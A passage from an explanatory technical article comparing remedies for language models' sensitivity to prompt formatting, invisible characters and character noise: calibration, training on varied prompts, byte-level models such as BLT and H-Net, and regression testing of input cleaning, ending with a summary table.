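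Calibration works only when the model chooses from a fixed list of labels and the developer can see their probabilities, so it can't help a chatbot that writes free text. It also assumes the labels are about equally common. If 90% of the tweets really are negative, calibration treats part of that real pattern as model bias and removes it. When the researchers made one label account for 90% of each task, calibration went from ranking slightly above the ordinary prompt to ranking below it.

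Another method penalized answers that changed when the program replaced random tokens in the prompt. It needed several runs per question and ranked last of the five methods on a measure of correct classification.

### Training a model on varied prompts

A developer can train the model to be less sensitive to the variation instead of repairing prompts one at a time. The simplest way is to add altered copies of the training examples with the same answers. Seleznyov and colleagues did this with different separators, spacing and labels, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy was well above that of the methods without training, but the spread was significantly smaller in only one of the eight models and significantly larger in another. When the training examples came from a different dataset than the test tasks, accuracy fell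 below that of the model without this training.

A more elaborate approach also rewards the model for making the same predictions for two versions of a prompt. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which here has three parts:

loss = λ₁ × (error on the original) + λ₂ × (error on the altered version) + λ₃ × (difference between the two predictions)

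The λs set how much each part counts. In the same comparison, adding this kind of penalty gave all the models shown a larger spread and lower accuracy than training on varied formats alone.

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared such methods in more detail. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new kinds of tasks. Each dataset came with several templates that worded or structured the same question differently. They scored replies with Rouge-L, which measures how closely a reply matches the expected text on a scale from 0 to 1.

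Training on several templates helped the small models most. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.210 on its worst template after training on one template per dataset, and 0.363 after training on several. For Qwen3-0.6B, the worst score rose from 0.308 to 0.449. But for Llama 3.1 8B, several of the multi-template methods lowered the worst score. Across all the methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance.

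Small models did best when each training batch used a single template and the next batch used a different one. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each calculated from one batch of examples. When a batch contained every template for the same example, the changes calculated from different templates went in opposite directions for 57% to 64% of the parameters and partly cancelled out.

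The more elaborate methods were seldom worth the added complexity. PPCL, which uses the three-part loss, brought the Llama models' predictions closer together on held-out examples from the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. CoIN trains a model to form similar internal representations of equivalent prompts. It separated equivalent from different prompts very well when the answer was attached, as in training, but hardly at all from the prompt alone. However, CoIN gave Qwen3-8B the best average score of any method, and PPCL did best for Llama 3.1 8B on another measure of accuracy. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned some settings of the two methods only partly or not at all.

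Sun, Shaib and Wallace used the idea behind CoIN earlier, in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023). They trained only a few extra vectors in front of the prompt so that equivalent instructions would get similar representations, and reported a consistent improvement. They worked with differently worded instructions, not added characters.

The two newer comparisons seem to disagree about plain training on varied prompts, but their setups differed. Seleznyov and colleagues gave a little extra training to models that could already follow instructions. Sadrieh and Štefánik used far more data and started from small models that had not been trained to follow instructions and so had much more to learn. Neither study trained on prompts with invisible characters or long runs of characters, so neither shows whether such training would protect a support chatbot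 from them.

Neither comparison included another option, randomized tokenization. During training, the tokenizer randomly skips some of its merges, so "processing" is sometimes one token and sometimes several. This should help most when a prompt ends partway through a usual token, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments. It is less promising for selectors between letters, because it would prepare a model for split words but not for the meaningless tokens between the pieces, which caused most of Qwen3-30B's loss in Zhuo and colleagues' tests.

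All these methods need access to the model's parameters, or at least to a company that offers training as a service. Seleznyov and colleagues point out that such companies usually give customers little control over the training.

### Models that read bytes

If tokenization causes part of the problem, a model could read bytes directly, but the sequences would be much longer. The *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024), or BLT, reduces the computation by grouping bytes into patches before the large model runs. A small model estimates the uncertainty of each next byte, and a new patch begins where that uncertainty rises above a threshold, often at the start of a word. The large model processes one patch at a time, and a light decoder turns its output back into bytes. The patches average about 4.5 bytes, roughly the length of a token, but they don't come from a fixed vocabulary.

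The researchers compared an 8-billion-parameter BLT with a model of the same size that used Llama 3's tokenizer and the same training data. The test was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a short passage, so guessing gives 25%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. It includes Llama 3.1 for comparison, which was trained on about 16 times as much text.

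| Change to the text | Llama 3 tokenizer | BLT | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| All capitals, with a space between characters | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 |
| 10% of characters deleted | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Random capitals | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| 20% of characters repeated, up to four times | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| All capitals | 72.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 |

BLT scored 4 to 12 points higher than the comparable model on every kind of noise. Its average over the five noisy rows is 65.1%. The paper prints 64.3%, which is also Llama 3.1's average and may be a copying error. An average of 65.1% is consistent with the 8-point advantage claimed in the paper's text.

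The row with spaces between characters is the closest to having a selector after every letter. BLT still lost almost 23 points on that test, and Llama 3.1 did better with an ordinary tokenizer, so more training data can compensate for an ordinary tokenizer on this kind of noise.

Results from a later design cast more doubt on that row. H-Net, from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns where to divide the bytes as part of its main training, rather than relying on a separate small model. At 1.3 billion parameters, its best version averaged 40.9% on the same five kinds of noise, against 32.3% for a model with a tokenizer. Nearly all the gain was on text with changed capitals and, to a lesser extent, deleted and repeated characters. With spaces between characters, H-Net scored 31.1% and the tokenized model 31.6%, both not far above guessing. *Adaptive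 Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports that another design coped better with noise than earlier byte models with fixed compression, also in tests at up to 1.3 billion parameters.

These models differ from ordinary ones in more than how they read text. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) isolated the tokenizer's effect by training 14 models of about a billion parameters with different tokenizers but the same design, starting values and data sources. They tested the models on simple questions in five languages with changes that real users make, such as typing Turkish on an English keyboard or using a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one. The model that read plain bytes was among the most robust, even though its fixed token budget meant it was trained on only about a fifth as much text as the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer.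 A model with an unusual tokenizer called TokenMonster, which doesn't read plain bytes, was also among the most robust. All 14 struggled with Unicode formatting such as letters in circles.

Reading bytes could even make the problem worse for invisible characters. A variation selector takes three or four bytes, so with one after every letter, the question would make up only a fifth to a quarter of what a plain byte model reads.

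None of these studies tested long runs of filler, and there are arguments both ways. BLT's small model predicts repetitive text easily, so it makes larger patches there. A thousand carriage returns might shrink to a few patches, leaving far less filler to draw the large model's attention. But the researchers treated this growth of patches as a problem, because it also happened in multiple-choice questions, and in their largest run they reset the small model's context at every line break. With that reset, a run of line breaks might not be compressed this way. Most of BLT's small models also use no more than the previous 512 bytes, so in the middle of a long run their input would be only copies of the same character. In a byte model without patches, each carriage return still takes up its own position, as it does with a tokenizer that has no merged token for a run.

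Changing to a byte model is also a much bigger step than adding a cleaning program. A developer who rents a commercial model can't change how it processes text, and an existing open model loses accuracy when converted. A byte model that the BLT researchers built from the parameters of Llama 3.1 scored 76.1% on HellaSwag, compared with 80.7% for the original, and 63.7% on MMLU, compared with 66.3%.

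### Testing again after each change

Regression tests, such as those Giskard generates from a scan's findings, can show whether a remedy still works after the model or prompt changes.

The cleaning program is the easiest part to test, because the right output is an exact string. The developer can store pairs of inputs and expected outputs, then check them in a fraction of a second without calling a model. Half of the pairs should contain text to clean, such as a trailing space, a zero-width space inside a word, selectors after every letter, and long runs of both forms of backspace. The other half should contain text that must stay unchanged, such as a Persian sentence, a family emoji, a file path and a few lines of Python. Without the second half, a change that makes the cleaning stricter could corrupt some customers' questions and still pass every test.

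Tests of the model's answers take more work and are less certain, so it makes sense to limit them to what remains after cleaning. For the support chatbot, that means the 20 leftover copies of `\b`, stray punctuation, and the developer's choice of separator. Each needs a rerun baseline, which must be measured again for every new model. If a comparison between two separators shows a difference, the developer can use the better one, which adds no work per question. The comparison has to be repeated for each new model, because the best separator for one model may be a poor one for another.

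The table sets each remedy against the main kinds of insertion. "No direct evidence" means that the trials described here didn't cover the combination.

| Remedy | Stray space or invisible character | Invisible character after every letter | Long run | Separator between examples | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the input | removes it | removes it | removes most of it | can't help | certain where the tokens become identical, no trial for shortened runs |
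| Repair prompt | unnecessary if a program can delete it | helps with one per letter, hardly with three | no direct evidence | can't help | fair for typing errors in older models, weak for current ones |
| Several formats and a vote | no direct evidence | no direct evidence | unlikely to help if every copy contains the run | reduces the effect | fair, from two large models on ten tasks |
| Batch calibration | no direct evidence | no direct evidence | no direct evidence | reduces the effect when the answer is a label | good for small models with balanced labels |
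| Training on varied prompts | no direct evidence | no direct evidence | no direct evidence | mixed results | fair, but only for models up to 9 billion parameters |
| Reading bytes | no direct evidence | helped one model with spaces between letters, not another | no direct evidence | no direct evidence | fair for typing errors and capitals, weak for added characters |
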